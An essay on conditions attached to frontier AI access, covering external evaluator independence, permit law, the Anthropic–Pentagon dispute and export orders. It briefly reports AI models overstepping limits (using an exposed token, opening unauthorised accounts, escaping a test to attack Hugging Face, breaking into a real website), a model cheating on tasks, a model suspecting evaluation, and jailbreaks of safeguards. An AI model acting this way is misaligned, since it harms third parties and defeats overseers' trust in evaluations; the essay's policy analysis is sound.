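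The reports show that a member of the American cabinet could promise foreign banks access to a private company's model. An official who can speed up access for a friendly government may also be able to delay it for one quarrelling with Washington over tariffs. Delaying access would be a poor way to protect American banks, which lend to Japanese banks and exchange payments with them every day. If thieves shut down one of the three Japanese banks, its American partners would soon be missing money.

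### Which conditions remain?

The US order of June 2026 interrupted access to a newer version, Mythos 5, but by the autumn Anthropic was offering its security models much more widely. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, in place since 6 October. Security teams, volunteer maintainers of open-source software and independent researchers can apply for the lowest level, and Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. They must prove their identity and protect their accounts. The higher levels let users practise attacks on systems they have permission to test, and require evidence such as professional certificates and background checks.

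Most of these conditions make misuse less likely without keeping out many genuine defenders. The bans on extortion and mass destruction of data place no burden on defenders. The rule that Anthropic must normally be able to retain users' data is more of a burden, because a company may not want an outsider to hold records of its weaknesses. But without records, it would be hard to catch a user who lied about their intentions.

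Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level, which covers attacks on systems such as power grids and payments between banks. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and need this level to do it. They must also confirm that they have strict security controls, including background checks and managed devices with malware protection. These published criteria all concern security, but a European grid operator must rely on the US government to judge its application on security alone. If officials began to favour countries that bought American gas, the operator would have no obvious way to find out.

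### Why doesn't access alone protect people?

Finding a software flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these. About 90% of those checked were real, but only 62% were both real and as serious as the model had estimated.

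Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they had repaired 75 of them. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic had probably missed some repairs that nobody announced. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already sorting through large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to repair on average.

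The 75 repairs covered about 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and it had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws that looked equally serious. Anthropic had also sent 1,129 unchecked reports, of all severities, to maintainers who had asked for them, which left the maintainers to work out which flaws were real. In June Anthropic still described the bottleneck in cybersecurity as checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them.

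Companies can fix flaws faster when they own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a separate security tool to business customers, those customers used it with a publicly available model to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos. A large company with its own engineers therefore gains a lot from access, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used library in their spare time may mainly get a longer list of flaws to fix.

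For that volunteer, the scarce good is time. Anthropic has begun to address this with a $35 million fund of credits for groups that help open-source maintainers secure their software, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits pay for the use of Anthropic's models, which can draft repairs. Somebody who knows the software still has to check that a repair doesn't break anything, and users then have to install it.

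## Can safety testing be independent when the developer controls the testers' access?

Companies that use Mythos under Project Glasswing look for flaws in their own software. External evaluators look for dangers in the model itself, so they need access from the company whose product they are judging. A developer's own staff can find many of these dangers, but the purpose of outside testing is to produce findings that people can rely on even if they don't trust the developer.

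An evaluator may be lenient, hoping to be invited back, but a developer can also undermine an honest evaluator's findings. The developer may insist on approving the report before publication, allow only a few days for testing, or provide a version of the model that doesn't show its full capabilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous. An honest tester with enough time catches 18 of them, so 82 models get a clean report and one in 41 of those is dangerous. If the tester reports only half of the dangerous models it finds, 91 models get a clean report and about one in eight of those is dangerous. An honest tester with time to catch only nine dangerous models would produce the same result. Readers can't tell from a clean report which of these testers wrote it, so they have reason to discount clean reports from all three.

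### Who paid the pollution auditors in Gujarat?

The best experiment on this problem concerns pollution audits of factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier plants to submit a yearly audit, and the plants hire and pay the auditors themselves. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system.

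| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) | A central pool, 45,000 rupees ($900) on average |
| Who checked the readings | Rarely anyone | Independent engineers, who repeated a random 20% |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000 |

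A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors charging the usual price probably never took all the samples.

Towards the end of the second year, engineers also made unannounced checks at plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants as just below the limit, but the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

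The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them. The improvement therefore came from changing the incentives rather than from selecting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, seem to have made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average also depends on a few extremely dirty comparison plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

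Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so their experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant can bribe an auditor whom nobody checks, even if it didn't choose that auditor. And if plants still choose their auditors, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks a few readings.

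### What do AI developers ask of their testers?

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators must get written approval before publishing their work, and the excerpts treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit refusals to those grounds. It also says no payment depends on the results. This promise is valuable, but it doesn't cover invitations to test future models.

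The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, compared eight developers in 2025, relying heavily on the companies' own answers. The table also includes Anthropic's testing time, taken from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest test before release | Publication |
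|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early version of the model | About a week | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Version without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks | With approval, except for independent tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Safety filters switched off | Three to five weeks | Company staff wrote the reports and didn't name the testers |
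| xAI, Grok 4 | Version without safety training or filters | More than five weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Version without safety training or filters | Not stated | Without approval once the model is out |

The institute found no mention of external testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends developers' discretion to choose the timing and depth of testers' involvement most likely to produce useful results, while giving them "only the minimum information necessary". This is sensible security advice, but it lets the developer decide what a test of its own product requires.

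Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that would at least make the terms clear. At the first, evaluators can question the model, read its reasoning and turn off its safety filters. At the second, they can also retrain it on their own data and see the probabilities it gives to possible next words, which can expose abilities that questioning misses. At the third, they can inspect and alter the model's internal workings and read the developer's full test reports. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third.

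They think developers could offer the second level today. They warn that evaluators given only one to three weeks often find just the obvious problems, because that leaves no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. They found no developer that had allowed more than 20 business days, although xAI's answer to the institute suggests it had.

Deeper access can change what evaluators learn from a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the evaluator Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, which was reassuring. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected it was being tested. Without that access, Apollo would have seen only the correct answers.

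### Did the incidents of 2026 justify tighter terms?

Developers have good reasons to worry about security. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills with internet access on and some safeguards off. According to OpenAI (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another lab's model had left exposed, and opened accounts with outside services without authorisation. At Irregular, a security testing firm, a configuration mistake connected a test that was meant to be sealed to the internet. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a similar incident on an outside testing company's misconfiguration.

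Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and spent its credits on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR responded by spending more on security.

On 4 August OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing, but announced no finished rules. Irregular paused the affected tests and began writing a guide to running them safely. OpenAI's review would cover requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, test isolation, password handling, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. These topics concern containment and don't include control over conclusions. But if the review led OpenAI to refuse most requests for lowered safeguards, tests would become safer but reveal less about what its models can do.

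A separate incident in July showed how much an investigation can depend on the developer. OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another research group, then spent six days at OpenAI and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They concentrated on one week in July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies. METR took no payment, according to the report's introduction, which is reproduced in FIE UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

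The investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader objected that OpenAI could refuse future access if it disliked the findings. The same reader praised the investigators' work and gave no evidence that they had softened it. OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when the first two days proved too short.

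METR hasn't publicly answered OpenAI's August review point by point, but its proposals would give outsiders much more access. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

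### Which conditions does testing need?

Some conditions protect both the model and the test. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists dangers that include theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after a test ends. Google supported the project, but the remedies are ordinary security practice, such as giving evaluators only the access a test requires, for a limited time. A developer can also fairly ask evaluators to remove trade secrets from what they publish, or to delay describing a flaw until the developer has had time to fix it.

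OpenAI's request that evaluators run at least one baseline test in Codex, its coding tool, is defensible too. A model may fail a long task in a crude testing setup and complete it in a better one, so the request can prevent evaluators from underestimating how dangerous the model is. It would become a problem if OpenAI stopped them from also using their own setups.

By contrast, a developer defeats the purpose of outside testing if it controls the conclusions or gives access as a reward for favourable ones. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people cause biological harm, has published rules against both. It chooses its own methods, controls the analysis in its public reports and refuses funding that depends on results. Developers see a report early and can identify confidential business information, but they may not remove a result because it looks bad. SecureBio also tells readers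 when it had too little access and whether redactions affect its conclusions.

These rules are hard to reconcile with a contract that lets OpenAI refuse publication without giving a reason. SecureBio has published its own report on GPT-5.5, so it and OpenAI have managed to work together. But if OpenAI refused, an evaluator bound by such a contract couldn't publish the report it had already written, though it could turn down the next job.

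The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible and, where feasible, give enough detail for others to repeat a test. According to a summary by UK AISI, evaluators could still withhold instructions for making weapons or bypassing safeguards. Neither exception would prevent them from reporting that a model failed.

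### Is AI testing biased, or is there only an incentive for bias?

The Gujarat experiment measured bias directly, by comparing auditors' reports with independent readings from the same plants. There appears to be no comparable experiment on AI evaluators. Developers have contractual power over evaluators, and evaluators can miss dangers because testing periods are short, but neither fact shows that evaluators have changed their conclusions to please a developer.

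Testers who depend on a developer for access do sometimes publish findings that are awkward for it. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 hours after discovering that the model had cheated on some of them. The UK institute found a single method of getting past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI itself cited both findings. But a government institute may depend less on a developer's goodwill than a small non-profit does. And if a developer had blocked a damaging report, outsiders might never know it existed.

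Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) provides more direct evidence that developers obstruct uninvited researchers. It reports that AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service, or suspend researchers who report flaws. These practices can keep unfavourable findings from the public even if every invited evaluator is honest.

### What would make evaluators less dependent?

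Legal protection would help researchers who test models without an invitation. Stanford HAI examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. It proposes a safe harbour, a commitment that developers won't ban or sue people who test their models in good faith. Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already have similar protections, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in 2024 asking for the same in AI. But a safe harbour mainly helps people test models they can already use, so it wouldn't give anyone access before release.

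The European Union's code of practice comes closer to access by right. Developers that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, and must give them adequate access, information and time. For most tests, the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate. Developers are excused if they have shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception implies that developers still choose their evaluators, so an evaluator known for being strict could get no work.

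A third party could handle the payments to evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. This would reduce evaluators' dependence on any one company, but Duflo and colleagues point out that central payment alone would have left the plants they studied free to look for a lenient auditor. Payment may matter even less in AI, since METR refuses developers' money but still needs their permission to see an unreleased model.

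The Gujarat reform therefore suggests that someone other than the developer should also assign the evaluators, and that a second team should repeat some of their tests. Both steps are harder in AI. Engineers can measure soot with standard equipment, but evaluators disagree about how to measure a model's dangers, so a second team might get a different result even if both teams were honest. There are also few qualified organisations. If only two or three could test for a particular danger, the developer could make a good guess at which one would be assigned, and the second team might be hoping to hire the people whose work it was checking.

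## When may permission to release an AI model be tied to other demands?

A government that decides whether a developer may release a model controls the developer's income from it, so the developer will agree to a lot to get permission. If the permit exists to keep dangerous models away from the public, officials can fairly require safety tests, because they need the tests to tell which models are dangerous. They can also require repairs when a test reveals a danger. But a demand that the developer drop a lawsuit against the government does nothing to make the model safer.

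The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for offering a general-purpose model in Europe, though it doesn't require a permit. Developers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. These conditions are all related to safety. The Act also requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which has little to do with whether a model could help someone make a weapon. But the Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as safety, and EU law counts intellectual property among those rights, so the copyright condition fits the Act, though it wouldn't fit a permit concerned only with safety.

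American law does not require a permit to release an AI model, but several bills pending in early December 2026 would regulate frontier models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. These conditions also concern harm from the model, and the main dispute is over who may set them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in those three areas. Trahan's November outline would let more protective state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

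### How do American courts judge conditions?

American courts have developed tests for conditions mainly in disputes over building permits and grants. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission objected that the house would block the view of the sea from the road, but agreed to grant the permit if the family let the public walk across their strip of beach. The Supreme Court ruled for the family. It said the commission could have required a public viewing spot, but a path along the beach would not help people on the road see the water. A condition must have an "essential nexus", or connection, with the harm that would justify refusing the permit.

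In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court also limited how much a government may ask, holding that a demand must be roughly proportional to the harm a project would cause. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her shop and pave its car park. The city asked her for creekside land for a public greenway and a strip for a cycle path. Both demands had some connection to her plans, since paving worsens floods and a bigger shop attracts traffic. But the city hadn't shown why flood control required public access to the land, or that the path would take enough cars off the road.

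Courts apply a looser test to grants to states. Congress withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and South Dakota objected because it let 19-year-olds buy weak beer. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court upheld the condition because it was clear, it served the highway programme's goal of safe travel, and the state could afford to refuse. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), states that declined to expand Medicaid stood to lose all their existing Medicaid money, more than 10% of an average state's budget. The Court held that this left states no real choice, and it allowed the government to withhold only the new money.

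A third kind of case concerns speech. A 2003 law required groups that took American HIV funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use that money to control what American grantees say outside the funded programme. In 2020 the Court ruled that the grantees' foreign affiliates have no such protection, which helps explain how the Mexico City Policy can restrict foreign charities.

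| Rulings | What they govern | How they bear on AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Nollan* and *Dolan* | Demands for property in return for permission to build | By analogy, because a model release is not a use of land |
| *Dole* and *NFIB* | Conditions on federal grants to states | Directly, where a grant depends on a state's AI laws |
| *Alliance for Open Society* | Conditions on what grantees say outside the programme | Directly for AI groups that take such grants, and by analogy for release permits |

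### Can broadband money depend on a state's AI laws?

In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to deny some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Congress created the $42.45 billion programme in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The order affects the roughly $21 billion that remains after construction. Senators of both parties say that money is also for uses such as job training, remote medical care and help for small rural businesses (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

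The order does give a reason related to broadband. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Non-Deployment Funds Unlikely to be Clawed Back, Experts Say* (2026), it required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the programme, to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects, AI applications that need fast networks, and the goal of connecting everyone. People may have less use for fast internet if state laws keep useful AI services off the market. But a Missouri bill that would make a person or company liable for harm caused by AI wouldn't stop anyone from laying cable or teaching a farmer to use email.

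The condition looks weak under *Dole*, even though that test requires only a loose connection to the grant's purpose. States can't tell from the word "onerous" which laws to change. The president also added the condition after Congress had set up the programme, whereas Congress itself wrote the drinking-age rule in *Dole*. House Democrats called the condition "blatantly unlawful" in a letter quoted in Broadband Breakfast (*Roth*, 2026). NTIA's chief of staff said it would affect only a handful of states, whose laws directly affect AI development. The states have a weaker argument under *NFIB*, because the broadband grant is a one-time sum and much smaller than Medicaid funding.

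NTIA was supposed to define "onerous" in March 2026. In September it announced another round of construction and again put off naming the ineligible states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Until NTIA names them, a state will struggle to show a court what it has lost.

The threat seems to have influenced lawmakers anyway. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that some in Missouri hesitated over the liability bill because they feared losing $900 million. Louisiana representatives dropped or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them that the White House opposed them, though that pressure may not have depended on the broadband money. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the order singled out Colorado's AI law. Colorado replaced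 that law with a weaker one in May 2026, but the state was also facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, so the broadband threat may have had little to do with the change.

The people waiting for the money had no part in writing these laws. About one in five rural Americans lacks broadband, according to KMUW's *Federal delays are holding up $21 billion for rural internet projects* (2026). Michigan has more than half a billion dollars on hold, and its chief connectivity officer says his office can't plan budgets or hire staff. The AI condition is only one cause of the delay, since NTIA had withdrawn approval for these uses of the money six months before the order.

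### What did the Pentagon demand from Anthropic?

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded access to Anthropic's Claude models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, decides how to fight. It also worried that a company with moral objections might alter a model to block military tasks.

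On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused. That label lets the government shut a supplier out of sensitive contracts. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

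Both sides had set related conditions, since each concerned how the Pentagon would use Claude. They could have parted ways, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The penalties are harder to justify. As written, Hegseth's announcement would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. If we apply *Dolan* by analogy, that is far out of proportion to any danger Claude posed inside a military system.

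Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. One of the laws concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic planned sabotage. Anthropic couldn't reach or change a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. She also noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

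On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the Pentagon under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, even with good intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges said they had "no quarrel" with the Californian court's conclusions under the narrower law.

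The two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin stressed that the penalties came a day after Amodei publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms, and that officials attacked the company's rhetoric when announcing the penalties. The appeals court found that the contract dispute was the cause, since the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through the company's years of public advocacy for AI safety (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful limits officials disliked.

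The second designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

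### Was the June order about security or leverage?

On 12 June 2026, while both cases were pending, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. It runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has more safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

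The government said it was protecting national security, and its concern was apparently a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. There is a serious case for acting quickly against a jailbreak. Fable shared the hacking abilities that had led Anthropic to limit an earlier Mythos model to selected defenders, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them. If a jailbreak spread, criminals could attack hospitals before anyone repaired the safeguards. Anthropic had said perfect protection was probably impossible. Officials may also have had intelligence about foreign attackers that they couldn't share.

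Anthropic replied that the evidence was thin. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the US government hasn't published evidence that would settle the matter.

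Some critics suspected another motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic, it was hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush the company. A column in Business Standard said the order might be "strong-arming" after the Pentagon dispute, but also took the security question seriously. Neither showed that officials had asked Anthropic to change its military terms in return for lifting the controls.

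Later events count somewhat against the idea that the order was leverage in that dispute. The government let some vetted users back onto Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later, according to Mondaq. Anthropic hadn't dropped its lawsuits, which continued through the summer. OpenAI had agreed a deal with the Pentagon in February, yet it also faced limits on a new model that June. These facts suggest that officials were worried about powerful models in general, but they don't rule out hostility as one reason the government acted so abruptly against Anthropic.

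The order fits its security purpose only loosely. American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones, and the order shut out foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem. Export-control law mainly concerns foreign access, so the government may have used it simply because it was the fastest power available. Anthropic negotiated rather than challenge the order in court. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue, saying its Canadian teams had lost tools they needed.

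### Why did OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6?

Two weeks after the June order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials said they wanted early access to frontier models so they could identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before the models reached the public. OpenAI gave them details of the model's abilities and its first customers. It complied because it thought this was the best way to get to a wide release within weeks, but it said such a process shouldn't become permanent (TechCentral).

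Requiring a short preview for a few users is a related condition. The government has a reason to ask who those users are, since one of them might misuse the model. But approving customers, unlike testing alone, also lets officials favour some companies over others.

There was no court case because OpenAI had agreed to a request rather than received an order. But a developer that had seen the government force a rival's models offline could hardly consider the request optional. The legal tests for conditions help only if someone is willing to sue, and a developer that expects permission within weeks has little to gain from a lawsuit that could take months.

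### How do unclear criteria make leverage hard to detect?

Suppose a published rule says that a developer may release a model if testers fail to break its safeguards in 1,000 hours. If two models pass and officials approve one in a week and the other in three months, the second developer can ask why its approval took longer. Without a rule, officials can say that the second model worried them more. That may be true, but they would say the same if they were withholding approval until the developer agreed to an unrelated demand.

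The James Madison Institute argues that an administration that vets models before release can extract concessions from developers because it can block their revenue. It worries that demands could begin with safety and move on to what a model may say. This is a warning about how officials could use the power, not evidence that they have. Officials also don't have to make a demand, because a developer that has seen a rival lose access to customers can guess which criticisms to keep to itself.

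Outsiders could check little of the American process in June. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He blamed a lack of preparation, saying officials had dismissed the risks and hadn't hired the experts they now needed. If he is right, some of the decisions that looked like favouritism were improvised.

It is reasonable for officials to keep secret the exact questions they use to test whether a model will help with biological weapons. If they published the questions, a developer could train its model to refuse only those, and a terrorist could learn which information matters. These risks don't justify keeping secret the rules about who decides, how long a review may take and which kinds of danger count.

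### What happens to trust in the permit?

A safety permit is useful partly because other people can act on it. A hospital that can't test a model itself may rely on the government's approval, and may stop using a model if the government withdraws it. Tying the permit to other demands makes both the approval and its withdrawal less reliable as signs of whether the model is safe.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 100 models are dangerous and officials can tell exactly which ones. If they consider only safety, they hold back those 10 and approve the rest. Now suppose they approve two of the dangerous models because the developers did them favours, and hold back eight safe ones because the developers refused. They then hold back 16 models, only half of which are dangerous, and two of the 84 models they approve are dangerous, up from none.

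Trust can fall even if officials never make such a trade. A foreign bank that heard about the June order couldn't tell whether the reason was a serious flaw in Fable or a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. If the bank assumes that a dispute is behind the next order, it may ignore a real warning. It may also decide that American models are too unreliable to build on and switch to an open model that no government has reviewed.

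Developers may also become less willing to report problems. The June order apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, according to Transformer. A developer has good reason to report a flaw if it believes officials will use the report only to fix it, but may keep quiet if it fears they will use the report to punish it in a dispute over a military contract. Officials will then have to decide whether the model is safe without knowing about the flaw.

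## How can a condition be designed so that the good still does its work?

The earlier test compared giving a good freely with making all of it conditional. Providers can also choose something in between, such as guaranteeing part of the supply or exempting the uses that people can't do without.

### Guarantee part of the supply

Suppose a group of countries supplies compute to a poorer country for its hospitals and universities. The whole supply is worth 100 for that purpose, and the government's commitment to AI safety rules is worth 50. The chance that the government commits is 0.3 if the supply is unconditional and 0.7 if all of it depends on the commitment. As with the vaccine in the earlier test, unconditional supply is worth 115 and fully conditional supply is worth 105.

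Now suppose the suppliers guarantee 60 and make only the other 40 conditional, and the chance of a commitment is 0.65. The total is

60 + 0.65 × (40 + 50) = 118.5

If r is the chance of a commitment under the split, the split beats free supply only if

60 + 90r > 115

which means that r must exceed about 0.61. At 0.55 the split would yield 109.5, which is worse than free supply but still better than making everything conditional. The guarantee therefore helps only if the smaller reward still wins most of the cooperation. If the suppliers held back just 10, a chance of 0.42 would be enough, but so small a reward might not move the government at all.

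The split also makes the threat easier to believe, because a refusal now costs the hospitals and universities 40 instead of 100.

This arithmetic treats every unit of compute as equally useful. If the guaranteed 60 units go to the most urgent work, they may achieve 80 of the 100, and the split yields 125.5 with the chance still at 0.65. The suppliers should guarantee what patients need most and hold back what the government wants most. These may well differ, since a minister may care more about a national research cluster than about reading scans in district hospitals.

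The Supreme Court imposed a split of this kind in its 2012 Medicaid ruling, which let the federal government withhold the new expansion money from states that refused to expand, but not their existing Medicaid money. Some states then refused. The guaranteed money still protected the people who depended on it, but those the expansion would have covered did not get that coverage.

### How did the Montreal Protocol win members?

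The 1987 Montreal Protocol combined a penalty for staying out with a reward for joining. Its members agreed to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. A country that stayed out would still get this protection, and could attract the CFC factories that members were closing.

UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty's original trade rules, required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members later banned exports to non-members and imports of products, such as refrigerators, that contained the main chemicals. They also considered banning goods made with CFCs, including electronics.

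The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) names South Korea as the most important example of a country influenced by the trade rules. By 1990 South Korea made about half of the CFCs it used, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and a ban on goods made with CFCs would have threatened its main markets. It joined the protocol in 1992. The next year, experts advised that detecting traces of CFCs in such goods would cost far more than it was worth, and members dropped the idea.

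The Montreal Protocol's trade rules weren't enough to get most poor countries to join. Few besides Mexico joined before 1990, and India and China, which had almost 40% of the world's people, would join only if richer members helped pay. In June 1990 members agreed to create a fund for poorer members' extra compliance costs. It began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to cover India and China. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that 17 countries had joined since June 1990.

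India and China joined because of the money. The trade rules then gave almost every other country a reason to join, because each new member shrank the market open to non-members. By 1997 the treaty had 163 members.

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) explains why governments believed the threat to ban CFC trade with non-members. If members had closed their own factories but kept buying CFCs from non-members, production would have moved there and the ozone layer would have been no safer. Banning the trade prevented this, so members had a reason to carry out the threat even if it changed nobody's mind, whereas a donor who threatens to withhold HIV drugs has no such reason.

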